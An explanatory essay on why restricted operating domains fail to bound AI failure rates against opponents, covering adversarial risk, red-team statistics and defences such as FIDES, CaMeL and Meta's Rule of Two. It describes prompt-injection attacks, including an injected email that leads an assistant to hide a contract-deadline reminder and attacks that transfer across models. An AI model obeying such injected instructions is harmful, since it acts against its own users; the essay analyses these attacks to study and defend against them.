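# Adversaries Who Deliberately Push Deployed AI Systems Out of Distribution

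## Familiar inputs, unfamiliar inputs and inputs chosen by an opponent

Machine-learning systems learn from examples and are most reliable on inputs that resemble those examples. As a common safety measure, developers test a system under stated conditions, then let it run unsupervised only where those conditions hold. This suits situations where nobody is trying to make the system fail, such as a self-driving car driving in rain. But some of the people who supply inputs to AI systems gain when the systems err, including attackers, fraudsters, business competitors and enemies in war. Researchers disagree about how far familiar conditions protect against such people, and about whether the failures these people cause are ordinary unreliability or a separate problem.

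### A bank's payment-screening model

A hypothetical bank trains a model on the payments its customers made between February and October and on its investigators' later findings about which were fraudulent. The model scores each new payment using the amount, the hour, the payee and the customer's recent history. The bank blocks payments that score above a threshold, and nobody reviews the rest. The bank kept a sample of payments from the same nine months out of the training data, and the model is wrong about one in a thousand of them.

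Then three things go wrong. A retired teacher who has never sent money abroad buys a boat in Croatia, and the model blocks her payment. In December, thousands of customers buy presents late at night from shops they have never used, and the model blocks many of those payments too. A thief with access to someone else's account sends himself a payment whose amount, hour and payee resemble the account holder's usual ones, and the model approves it.

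The *distribution* of payments is how often each kind of payment occurs. The distribution in daily use can drift away from the one in the training data, as it does in December. An input is *out of distribution* if inputs of its kind were rare or absent in the data that the developers used for training and testing. This is a matter of degree, and it depends on what counts as a kind, since almost every payment is new if you count its exact amount and time. The boat and many of the presents are out of distribution. They are examples of *natural novelty*, which is unfamiliar input that arises without anyone intending the system to fail.

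The thief's payment is an *adversarial input* because someone who gains from the error chose it. Anyone who chooses such inputs is an *opponent*.

All these mistakes come from inputs in the model's *error set*, which contains every input on which the model gives a wrong or harmful output. The error set is fixed once training ends, and nobody has a list of its contents. How often the bank receives one of these inputs depends on who is sending the payments.

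### Why "unfamiliar" and "adversarial" are different properties

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an input that an attacker designed to make a model err. Much of the research it reviewed had used the term more narrowly, for a small change to an image that the model had classified correctly. That use goes back to the discovery that a change too slight for a person to notice could make an image classifier change its label. The broader definition doesn't require the input itself to have any special features.

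Their stop sign example shows why the difference matters. A stop sign lying on the ground is an unfamiliar sight for a self-driving car. The wind may have blown it over, or a vandal who wants cars to crash may have knocked it down. The camera records the same picture in both cases, but only the vandal's sign is adversarial. A pedestrian whose shirt happens to have a road sign printed on it is also unusual and possibly dangerous, but not adversarial, because nobody is trying to attack the car.

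An adversarial input can also be ordinary. *Programming Satan's Computer* (Ross Anderson and Roger Needham, 1995) describes a fraud against the cash machines of a large British bank. The bank had stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card so that the machines could work offline, but had not tied the PIN to the account number. A thief could therefore change the account number on his own card, enter his own PIN and withdraw a stranger's money. The machine received a readable card, a matching PIN and a request for cash. A test for unusual inputs would have had little to detect, because honest customers produced the same inputs all day.

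### Restricted domains and the operational design domain

A *restricted domain* is the set of stated conditions within which a system may operate. The bank could, for example, let the model decide alone on domestic payments under €500 made in the daytime and leave everything else to clerks. A clerk would then review the boat payment. The argument against relying on such limits starts from the fact that a thief could stay within them, for instance by sending €490 to a domestic account at noon.

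In automated driving, engineers call the restricted domain the *operational design domain*. The engineering body SAE International defines it as the operating conditions for which a driving system is specifically designed, and BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2020) reproduces that definition. The conditions can include place, weather, time of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023) arranges the attributes in a hierarchy that separates fixed things, such as junctions and signs, from changing things, such as weather, light and traffic.

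Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in California, gives a working example in its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026). The domain covers freeways, city streets, rural roads, car parks and driveways, at every speed limit and every hour, within an area marked on a map. It includes all rain and fog but excludes driverless operation when snow or ice has built up widely on the road. If a car meets conditions outside its limits, its software should bring it to a "minimal risk condition", such as a controlled stop in a safe place.

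Other domains are much narrower. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' (DMV) *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders*, Zoox could test in clear conditions, light rain and fog, at up to 40 mph in Foster City and 45 mph in San Francisco. WeRide had permission for daytime only. Waymo itself once had tighter limits. An earlier DMV announcement confined its commercial service to parts of two counties, on roads with speed limits up to 65 mph, in rain and light fog. Companies widen the domain as their evidence grows. University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, a guide for developers, advises restricting the domain further if developers cannot demonstrate enough safety within the conditions they first chose.

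Regulators give the domain legal force. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a manufacturer must name the domain and certify that it designed its vehicles to be incapable of driving themselves outside it. For most cars, the manufacturer must also have completed at least 50,000 autonomous test miles on public roads throughout that domain, which ties permission to test experience. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft similarly asked manufacturers to describe the domain's geography, road type, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users, according to a law firm summary, Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

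None of these attributes describes anyone's purpose. A driver who cuts in front of a robotaxi because he is late and a driver who does it to make the robotaxi brake both count as traffic. California addresses hostile people in a separate certification, which concerns cyber-attacks, unauthorized intrusions and false vehicle control commands. But someone who holds up a misleading sign from the pavement hasn't broken into any system.

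### Natural risk and adversarial risk

Two quantities make the comparison exact. Write *x* for an input, *y* for the right answer, *f(x)* for the model's answer and *L* for the loss, the cost of giving that answer when *y* is right. Let *p* be the distribution of inputs in use. *Natural risk* is the average loss over inputs as they occur:

$$R_{\text{nat}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\big[\,L(f(x),\,y)\,\big]$$

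Now let an opponent intervene. For each starting input *x*, let *A(x)* be the set of inputs that the opponent can put in its place, including *x* itself, without changing the right answer. (A stolen payment stays stolen however the thief words the reference.) *Adversarial risk* is the average, over starting points, of the worst loss the opponent can cause from each:

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)} L(f(x'),\,y)\Big]$$

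The measure that Gilmer and colleagues found throughout the research on defences is a special case of adversarial risk in which *A(x)* contains every input that differs from *x* by less than some small amount, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If the opponent can change nothing, *A(x)* contains only *x*, and adversarial risk equals natural risk. Otherwise adversarial risk is at least as high and can be far higher.

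With the same 0-or-1 loss, the bank's model errs on one payment in a thousand, so its natural risk is 0.001. If an opponent can use permitted alterations to move 400 of every thousand payments into the error set, the adversarial risk is 0.4. The model and its error set are the same in both cases. The adversarial risk is higher because the errors, though rare, lie close to many ordinary payments, and an opponent only needs to start from a payment near an error.

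Adversarial risk is also harder to measure than natural risk. To estimate natural risk, the bank draws a random sample of payments, checks the model's answers and counts the mistakes. To measure adversarial risk, it has to find the worst alteration of each payment. In the setting that most defence research uses, this is computationally intractable in general, so researchers run an attack program that searches for a bad alteration and may miss the worst one. Gilmer and colleagues note that when the program misses it, the model looks more robust than it is.

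Even a perfect measurement would give only an average, which guarantees nothing about any particular input. It also averages over randomly drawn starting points, so it describes the risk from an opponent who must use whatever input comes along, and few attackers are that limited.

### How much freedom the opponent has

The second formula depends on *A(x)*. Gilmer and colleagues sorted opponents by the inputs they may submit and looked for a realistic case of each kind.

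| Kind of input | What the opponent may submit | Example in Gilmer and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so slightly that a person cannot tell | No convincing case found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped or refilmed to escape copyright matching |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real input | A disguise that defeats face recognition while guards look on |
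| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required payload | Spam that must still advertise; malware that must still run |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | An attempt to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Their main complaint is that most of the defence research they reviewed fits the first row best. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it instead of designing a subtle pattern that works in different light and from different angles. Small alterations remain useful for studying how models work, but opponents rarely have a reason to limit themselves to such changes.

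The bank's thief fits the row for content constraints because his payment must deliver money to an account he controls, but he can choose everything else about it. Since he does not start from a randomly drawn payment, *A(x)* is the same set for every *x*, and the averaging drops out of the formula. With a 0-or-1 loss, adversarial risk is 1 if the error set contains at least one payment that would serve him, and 0 otherwise. Reducing the model's errors from one in a thousand to one in a million need not change this risk, although it may make a useful payment harder to find.

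The difficulty also depends on the opponent, which the bank would have to describe in a *threat model*, a statement of what an opponent wants, knows and can change. An opponent may need one specific error or accept any error, and may know the model's internals or only be able to submit inputs and watch what happens, perhaps a limited number of times. The order of moves also matters. If thieves settle on a method before the bank builds its model, the bank can train on the recognisable pattern of payments their method produces. If they adjust their method to the model after the bank deploys it, the bank has no stable distribution of attacks to learn, as Gilmer and colleagues point out.

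### Murphy's computer and Satan's computer

Computer security researchers had a name for this difference well before deep learning. Anderson and Needham were writing about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages that computers use to identify one another. Even though a protocol can have as few as two to five messages, a flaw in one well-known protocol went unnoticed for twelve years, and a flaw in another, which Needham had helped to design, went unnoticed for seventeen. Ordinary use was a poor test for these flaws because honest users following the protocol had no reason to send the combinations of messages that exposed them.

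They wrote that designing such a protocol means programming Satan's computer, a machine whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". They contrasted it with Murphy's computer, named after the adage that whatever can go wrong will. The security writer Bruce Schneier explained the difference in his 2001 foreword to Anderson's *Security Engineering*: a reliable program has to withstand random errors and mistakes, while a secure one has to withstand an intelligent adversary who keeps trying to make it fail in the worst way at the worst time.

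Natural risk is the measure to use for Murphy's computer, and adversarial risk is the one to use for Satan's. The analogy with learned models is imperfect, because designers could fix several of the broken protocols by adding the participants' names to the messages, while a model with an unknown set of errors has no such simple fix. Anderson and Needham hoped that lessons from Satan's computer would also help with the more common task of programming Murphy's.

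That hope is relevant to a dispute about *trustworthy autonomy*, meaning operation without case-by-case human approval, at a failure rate that someone can justify in advance. One question is whether keeping an AI system to familiar conditions still justifies such a rate once an opponent chooses the inputs. Another is whether failures from natural novelty and failures from adversarial inputs are one problem, so that progress on either helps with the other, or two problems that need separate solutions.

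## The argument that a familiar domain gives no protection against an opponent

People who answer no to the first of these questions usually rely on four premises:

1. The system fails on at least one input that an outsider could get to it.
2. A restricted domain keeps the failure rate low by keeping inputs familiar, so that the inputs on which the system fails rarely arrive.
3. An opponent controls part of the input.
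4. The opponent gains when the system fails, and can search for inputs that make it fail.

They conclude that a failure rate measured in the familiar domain does not bound the failure rate in use.

The second premise describes accepted engineering practice. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) surveys how several industries certify critical systems and reports target failure rates in aviation from one per thousand hours for low-risk functions to one per billion hours for the most critical. The road-vehicle standard bases its targets on how badly a failure could hurt someone, how easily the driver could recover, and how often the dangerous situation comes up. A manufacturer can therefore meet a target by making the situation rarer, and Lohn gives the example of keeping autonomous vehicles in sunny, dry places. Moving the cars to Arizona avoids snow, but someone who wants them to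 crash can still target them there.

In *A Brief Introduction to Information Security*, Böhme and Moore (2013) explain Schneier's contrast between reliable and secure programs in terms of failure rates. An average failure rate is often enough when dealing with accidents, but an attacker can anticipate any simple probabilistic rule and adapt to it. Security engineers therefore consider a system insecure if they find any attack that works.

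The philosopher David Danks applied the argument to military AI in an essay for IEEE Spectrum. He granted that attacks take effort, and that developers of civilian systems might reasonably hope the everyday world "will not conspire to deceive them". For defence systems he called this confidence "almost certainly unwarranted", since the other side has the time and ability to construct attacks. Armies most want to send robots into enemy-held areas because those are the riskiest for soldiers, but the enemy also has the most control there over what a robot's sensors pick up.

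### Why the measured rate stops being a bound

Let *p* now be the distribution of inputs in the familiar domain, where the developers measured natural risk, and let *q* be the distribution in use once an opponent is sending some of the inputs. For each input, *w(x) = q(x)/p(x)* is the ratio between its frequency in use and its frequency in testing. Write *L(x)* for the loss on input *x*, and *W* for the largest value of the ratio. Then

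$$R_{\text{use}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[L(x)]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[w(x)\,L(x)]\;\le\; W\,R_{\text{nat}}$$

The middle step weights each test input by the ratio of its frequency in use to its frequency in testing. Risk in use is therefore at most the natural risk multiplied by the largest such ratio.

This guarantee is useful for natural drift. If no kind of payment becomes more than five times as common in December as it was in the bank's test, *W* is 5, and an error rate of one in a thousand can rise to one in two hundred at worst. Statisticians use the same ratio to correct a model for such changes. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the existing work assumes either that the ratio has an upper limit or that the statistician knows the ratio exactly.

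Neither assumption is justified when there is an opponent. If the opponent sends a share *ε* of all inputs, always the same input *x\**, and everyone else behaves as before, the ratio at *x\** is about *ε/p(x\*)*. The ratio grows as the input becomes rarer in testing, and it has no limit for an input that never occurred there. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same point about tests that find no harm. If all the failures lie in a region that the test almost never samples but that users or attackers almost always visit, the test will probably find no harm even though the system fails nearly every time in use. To rule this out, the tester needs an assumption that links the test and deployment distributions, such as a limit on *W*.

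The correction for drift assumes that a given input keeps the same right answer. A thief can break that assumption too, because €490 payments at noon were nearly always legitimate in the bank's records but may now usually be theft. The inequality still holds if *p* and *q* are defined over pairs of input and right answer, but the bank can't see the right answer when a payment arrives, so it can't check the ratio from its traffic alone.

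Suppose a company's model handles a million requests a day and fails on a single input that makes up one in a million ordinary requests. Without an opponent, the company has about one failure a day, and none on roughly 37% of days. If an opponent finds the failing input and sends it 10,000 times a day, the company has about 10,000 failures a day, a failure rate of 1%. If the opponent sent every request, every request would fail. In that case *W* is a million, so the bound on the failure rate is a million times one in a million, or 100%, which rules nothing out. The model has not changed, and if the company repeated its original test, it would again measure a failure rate of one in a million.

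An opponent who tried ordinary inputs at random would need a million attempts on average to find one that triggers the fault, which would take 100 days at 10,000 attempts a day. But the opponent has to search only once and can then reuse the input until somebody fixes the fault.

Repeating a successful attack is less reliable with language models than in this example. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents built on 13 models. They used *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to make it act against its user. When the organisers reran successful attacks on the same models, at least half worked again on Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models. At that rate, 10,000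 repetitions a day would cause at least 5,000 failures, still thousands of times the measured rate.

### What 6,000 failed attacks establish

A developer might respond by testing the system against attackers instead of ordinary users. If no attacker breaks it, that is evidence that it can withstand attack, and the developer can use statistics to estimate how strong the evidence is.

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability *r*, independently of the other trials. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is *(1 − r)ⁿ*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *r* at which that chance falls to 5%:

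$$(1-r)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad r\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

This is the *rule of three*. Medical researchers use it for side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 but warns that detecting no events doesn't show that a treatment causes none. Kaur applies it to red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. A model that gives no harmful answer to 520 test prompts could still give one to up to 0.57% of such prompts, or one in 174. To support a rate of one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

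In February 2026 the programmer Fernando Irarrázaval ran a public test of this kind. He gave an AI assistant an email address and invited strangers to make it reveal a file of secrets. The assistant ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and its only special protection was a short list of instructions, such as never to reveal credentials because of something in an email. Three days after announcing the challenge, he reported in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026) that about 1,600 senders had sent 4,000 emails and that none had worked. By the end there had been about 6,000 attempts, and all had failed. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the success rate of 3/6,000, or 0.05%.

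Even that limit is somewhat too low, because the rule assumes independent trials. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes, and if the first failed, the others were likely to fail for the same reason. Kaur argues that when an attacker adjusts each attempt based on the last, the whole campaign counts as one trial. If each sender counts once, the first 4,000 emails are 1,600 trials, and the limit rises to about 0.19%. All the senders also attacked the same assistant, which had a memory. After a few hundred attacks it began skipping emails as probable injections, and around the 500th it recorded that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. An assistant that receives one malicious email among fifty honest ones would not have that warning.

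More importantly, the limit applies only to opponents like those who tried. The rules on the challenge's site, hackmyclaw (2026), allowed attacks by email only and penalised automated mass sending. The prize eventually reached $1,000, which wouldn't pay for many days of an expert's time. Failed attempts got no reply, so senders had almost nothing to learn from. Irarrázaval noted that most attempts were single emails and that a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the assistant would be more dangerous.

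In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) was surprised that nobody had succeeded. He took the result as a sign that AI companies' training against prompt injection was making such attacks much harder. But he also wrote that the failed attempts gave "no guarantees" against someone with a more sophisticated approach, and he still advised against production systems in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

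The competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran suggests that attackers succeed more often when they have more information and can retry. Participants could see the conversation before the attack, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and could watch the agent's response and try again. Against Claude Opus 4.5, the predecessor of the model in Irarrázaval's challenge, 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts succeeded, which is ten times the upper limit from the email challenge. The models and tasks differed, so the gap can't be attributed to better-informed attackers alone, but it shows that a limit measured with one group of attackers may be a poor guide to how often another group will succeed.

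Skilled testers can learn more from fewer attempts. Kaur gives a hypothetical campaign that would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, the odds that the system is acceptably safe go up ninefold, which is as much evidence as a clean result on about 4,400 fixed prompts would give for a rare harm. But testers can estimate the 90% figure only by running the same campaign against a system they already know to be vulnerable, and Kaur found that almost no laboratory reports doing so. Singh (2026) also proved, in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, that a finite test cannot by itself bound the losses from an opponent who keeps access after the test ends.

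### Why a second system may not help

Engineers often achieve a low failure rate by combining less reliable parts. Lohn explains that under the road-vehicle standard, two components built to a middling safety level can together satisfy the highest level if they are properly independent. If two fraud checks each miss one bad payment in a thousand, and their misses are independent, only one bad payment in a million will get past both.

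The general formula for two systems *A* and *B* is

$$P(A\text{ and }B\text{ fail})=P(A\text{ fails})\times P(B\text{ fails}\mid A\text{ fails})$$

Independence means that the last factor is no larger than *B*'s ordinary failure rate. That may be roughly true of worn brake pads, but an opponent picks inputs for which the last factor is large.

Dziemian and colleagues measured this factor for real attacks by trying a sample of the successful attacks on each model against all the others. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. In the competition itself, no more than 8.5% of participants' attempts against any model had succeeded. An engineer who used one of the other models as a backup for Opus 4.5 and relied on that ordinary rate would have expected it to stop more than 90% of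 the attacks that got past Opus 4.5, but it would have stopped at most 56% of them.

The effect was much weaker in the other direction. None of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5, so a strong second system can stop some attacks that beat weaker ones. The sample of 44 attacks is small, and the organisers caution that participants could adapt a successful attack from one model to another, which may have inflated the transfer rates. However, real attackers can do this too.

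Even if two checks make independent errors, some payments can get past both. If a thief can choose among ten billion possible payments, and each check misses a random one in a thousand, about 10,000 payments get past both. The second check makes these harder to find, but an opponent who finds one can use it repeatedly. Redundancy also helps only where the opponent must beat every component. Where beating one is enough, Böhme and Moore's advice to watch the weakest link applies. For example, if two assistants can each open the same secret file, the second gives the thief another chance.

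Lohn observes that differences between human operators give some protection against a fault that affects a whole fleet at once. A trick that confuses one driver may not confuse the next, but a thousand cars running the same software all have the same errors.

This is one reason Danks recommended keeping people involved in decisions by military AI. People are typically unaffected by the alterations that make an image classifier mistake a turtle for a rifle, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes as the machine. But he recognized that intelligence agencies collect far more sensor data than people can look at, and that a person who sees only the software's summary may repeat its mistake. Human review is also weaker against inputs that look ordinary to everybody, such as the thief's €490 payment, which a bank clerk would probably approve too.

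### Leaving the domain unnoticed, and errors inside it

An opponent can defeat a restricted domain in two quite different ways, and writers who make the argument don't always separate them.

One way an opponent can defeat this protection is to take the system outside its domain without triggering the safeguards meant to stop it there. The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a report for policymakers from a research centre at Harvard, is mostly about this. A model that learns to recognise stop signs may train on photographs taken in sun and shade, by day and by night, and from many angles, but those photographs will not include every way a person could put tape on a sign. The data are finite and the possible artificial variations are infinite, so the report says the attacker has "an inherent advantage". A car that encounters a taped sign on a mapped road in good weather still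 meets every condition in its operational design domain, but its camera is receiving a kind of picture that nobody tested.

The infinite number of possible variations is weaker evidence of vulnerability than it seems, because natural variations are infinite too. No two photographs of a stop sign are identical, and models handle nearly all of them. The attacker needs one variation that works and that they can produce. The report also describes models as liable to fail completely on data even slightly different from their training data, but Lohn found that the image classifiers he tested got worse only gradually as inputs moved away from the training data, sometimes at a rate comparable to people's. Both observations can be right, because a gradual decline is an average over many departures from the training data, while an attacker chooses the worst one available.

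The other way is to find errors inside the domain, as with the thief's payment at noon. In the competition, Dziemian and colleagues deliberately chose harmful actions that belonged to the agent's ongoing task. In one scenario, an assistant was checking a user's email, and a malicious message led it to mark a reminder about an important contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary. Marking emails as read is normal for such an assistant, so a rule that confined it to ordinary email tasks would have permitted the whole attack.

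An opponent can usually find plenty of errors inside the domain. When Lohn wrote in 2020, the best image classifiers misclassified more than one image in a hundred, even when the images came from the same collection as their training data. He calculated that a system processing ten images a second would need 99.999997% accuracy to meet even the least demanding aviation target. Models have improved since then, but an opponent needs only one suitable error.

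The remedy depends on where the error lies. If an opponent has taken the system outside its domain, the restriction has failed, and better enforcement could help, for example with software that detects unfamiliar inputs. The argument is strongest when the error lies inside the domain, because the system fails there even if the restriction is perfectly enforced.

### Conditions under which the argument lapses

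Each premise can be false, and for many systems at least one of them is.

The third premise fails if the opponent has no way to supply inputs. This is true of a model that regulates a furnace from sensors inside a locked plant, provided nobody can tamper with the sensors or the wiring. If the opponent supplies only a share *ε* of the inputs, and the loss on any one input is at most 1, the opponent can raise the risk by at most *ε*, however large the ratio *W* becomes. A company that could show that outsiders supply no more than one input in 100,000 would therefore have a usable limit on the added risk. To show this, it would need to trace indirect routes as well as direct ones. In the competition, attackers without access to the agents' own systems reached them through product reviews, comments in computer code and advertisements beside a web page. The tape on the stop sign also reaches the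 car's software indirectly, through the camera.

Developers can easily underestimate the range of motives for making a system fail, although some failures may benefit nobody, such as a program mislabeling a stranger's holiday photographs. The Belfer Center lists hiding something, causing damage and, less obviously, making the operator lose faith in the system. An intruder might repeatedly trigger a security alarm with harmless events until the guards switch it off, so false alarms that look merely annoying in a safety analysis can help a burglar get in.

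The search may also cost more than it is worth. Suppose each attempt costs *c* and works with probability *π*, so that finding a working input costs about *c/π* on average. If each use of that input brings in *G*, and the opponent can use it *k* times before somebody fixes the fault, the search pays when

$$k\,G>\frac{c}{\pi}$$

If each attempt costs one cent and has a one-in-a-million chance of success, the search costs €10,000 on average. A thief who makes €490 each time recovers that with the 21st payment, but loses money if the bank notices the pattern and closes the gap after five. The original test still doesn't bound the failure rate, but a thief who works this out will go elsewhere. An enemy who wants to disable one radar on one particular night may find the search worthwhile, since a single success may be worth millions.

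The two accounts of military and civilian risk differ on how easy these attacks are. The Belfer Center stresses how cheap an attack can be, and puts the price of the tape at $1.50. Danks points out that the attacker must place the tape carefully, and that working out where takes significant effort. That effort matters more than the price of the tape, but an attacker can use the same work against many targets. Dziemian and colleagues found one family of nearly identical attacks, all from a single participant, that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on nine models.

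Searches also tend to get faster over time. Böhme and Moore say that any protection that relies on an attack requiring too much computation needs an expiry date. In their example, guessing a secret key takes four years on today's computers. If computers double in speed every 18 months, the same task will take three months on the computers available in six years, and less than a week on those available in twelve.

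Finally, an opponent may be unable to supply any input that the system gets wrong. A simple controller that reads two whole numbers between 0 and 255 can receive only 65,536 inputs, and engineers can check every one. If all the answers are right, the failure rate is zero under any distribution, including one that an opponent chooses. Ordinary testing can't establish this for a model that reads emails or camera images, because a sample of *n* inputs without failures only puts an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the failure rate. In the competition, nobody broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results. It may have had no exploitable errors in those scenarios, or the participants may have stopped before finding one.

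A restriction can take away some of the opponent's options even though it guarantees no failure rate, so the conclusion is also narrower than the claim that a familiar domain gives no protection. If the bank lets its model approve only domestic payments under €500, a thief who has found an error can no longer use it to send €50,000 abroad. This reduces *G* in the inequality, because the thief now needs about a hundred successful payments to steal what one payment could have taken before. The protection comes from the limit on the amount and would work just as well if every payment were unfamiliar.

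## The reply that limits belong on authority, not on inputs

A general reply to the argument builds on limits like the bank's €500 cap. Its proponents accept that an opponent will find inputs on which the system fails, so they restrict who may supply inputs and what the system may do in response. Neither restriction depends on the inputs being familiar.

Restricting who may supply inputs removes the third premise, that an opponent controls part of the input. Restricting what the system may do puts a ceiling on the loss. If no action open to the system can cost more than *C*, the loss *L(x)* is at most *C* on every input, so

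$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[L(x)]\le C\quad\text{for every distribution } q$$

The ratio *W* no longer appears in the bound. An engineer can justify this bound without knowing what the opponent will send, as long as the software that enforces the limit works. That software can be a few lines of conventional code, which is much easier to check than a learned model.

### How FIDES separates instructions from data

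AI agents are a hard case for both restrictions because much of their usefulness comes from reading what strangers write and acting on it. An agent's language model receives the user's request and the strangers' text as one stream, and it may follow instructions from either. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks that exploit this with an older attack on databases, in which hackers typed commands into forms meant for data. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the structure of each query before inserting the user's text, so the database could no longer treat the text as a command. Natural language has no grammar that separates commands from data, so several groups now enforce the separation in conventional software around the model.

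*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes one such design, Microsoft's FIDES. Its planner is a language model that chooses each step and acts through tools, such as functions that read email or send money. Suppose a user asks it to check the latest three emails and, if one requests a meeting, add the meeting to the calendar.

1. The user's request enters with the label "trusted". The planner calls the tool that reads email.
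2. The emails come back with the label "untrusted", because strangers can write them. The software stores their text out of the planner's sight and gives the planner only placeholders.
3. The planner asks a second language model whether the emails contain a meeting request. This model can read the text, but it has no tools, and the software forces it to answer yes or no.
4. The planner looks at the answer. A malicious email could make the answer wrong, but a single yes or no has no room for new instructions.
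5. If the answer is yes, the second model extracts the date and participants into another placeholder. The planner passes this to the calendar tool without reading it.
6. Before the tool runs, the software checks the labels against a fixed policy.

Anything the planner decides after reading untrusted text becomes untrusted too. The basic policy allows an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if no untrusted text influenced the choice of action, though it can make an exception when the text supplied only a yes-or-no answer. A second policy lets information go only to people entitled to read it. If the planner read an email telling it to forward the user's mailbox to a stranger and tried to obey, the software would block the message, even if nobody had ever seen an attack like it.

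Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and chat software. They left out the forced yes-or-no answers, which most tasks didn't need. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, 152 planted attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and none against FIDES, excluding cases the researchers judged benign or miscounted. Without attacks, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks, averaged over the four settings, while the unprotected agent completed 84%. With o1, a model that reasons at more length, FIDES completed 61% and the unprotected agent again completed 84%. Most of the failures with GPT-4o were by design. Many banking tasks, for example, told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy exists to prevent.

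The perfect score depends on correct labels. The researchers labeled a kind of data untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, but a company deploying an agent has no list of the attacks it will face. In one task, the user wanted the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent decided based on the amount, which was labeled trusted, without looking at the description. In a real bank, anyone who sends a payment chooses its amount, so a stranger might be able to trigger the password change.

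CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), fixes more in advance by turning the user's request into a short program before the agent reads any outside data. It then tracks where each value in the program came from. Narisetty and colleagues report that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded.

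### Meta's Rule of Two

Developers can apply the same idea without tracking any data. According to Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session, until models can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world

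An email assistant with all three properties could read a malicious message, collect the user's private mail and send it to the attacker. Developers can block this attack by removing any one of them. They could let the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, run it in a test environment without private data, or let it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. If a task needs all three at once, Meta wants a person or another reliable check to supervise.

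The bank's payment model would fail this test. Strangers influence the payments it receives, it has access to customers' accounts, and its approval moves money. A clerk would have to check every payment, which is the work the bank built the model to avoid. Most of banks' older ways of handling this problem limit how much can go wrong at once.

### Caps, approvals, delays and refunds

Suppose thieves make 10,000 attempts a day to get a payment past the bank's model, and 2% succeed. The expected daily loss is the number of attempts times the success rate times the cap on each payment.

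| Cap per payment | Successful thefts a day | Expected daily loss | Value of one attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €50 | 200 | €10,000 | €1 |
| €5,000 | 200 | €1,000,000 | €100 |

The model is equally easy to fool under either cap. But if each attempt costs the thieves €2, for instance to buy stolen account details, they lose €10,000 a day under the lower cap and make €980,000 a day under the higher one. If an attempt costs them only a cent, the lower cap still reduces the damage but no longer deters them.

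The 2% is a measured rate, which may not hold against an opponent. If the thieves find a payment that always works, they can take €500,000 a day even with the €50 cap. A cap on the total is safer because it holds at any success rate and for any number of attempts. If the model may approve only €20,000 a day in payments to new payees, thieves can take no more than that by this route. However, thieves who use up the allowance also stop honest customers from paying new payees that day, so the cap may help someone who only wants to disrupt the bank.

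Limits on totals also help with AI agents. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, built a system that extracts limits from the user's request, such as a permitted recipient, a maximum transfer or a maximum number of emails. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks, 53.7% of attacks succeeded without a defence. Limits on single actions reduced this to 22.4%, and adding limits on totals reduced it to 9.1%. RATION also interrupts an agent that makes many more tool calls than agents previously made on similar tasks. This is another familiarity test, applied to actions instead of inputs, and an opponent could try to stay under its threshold.

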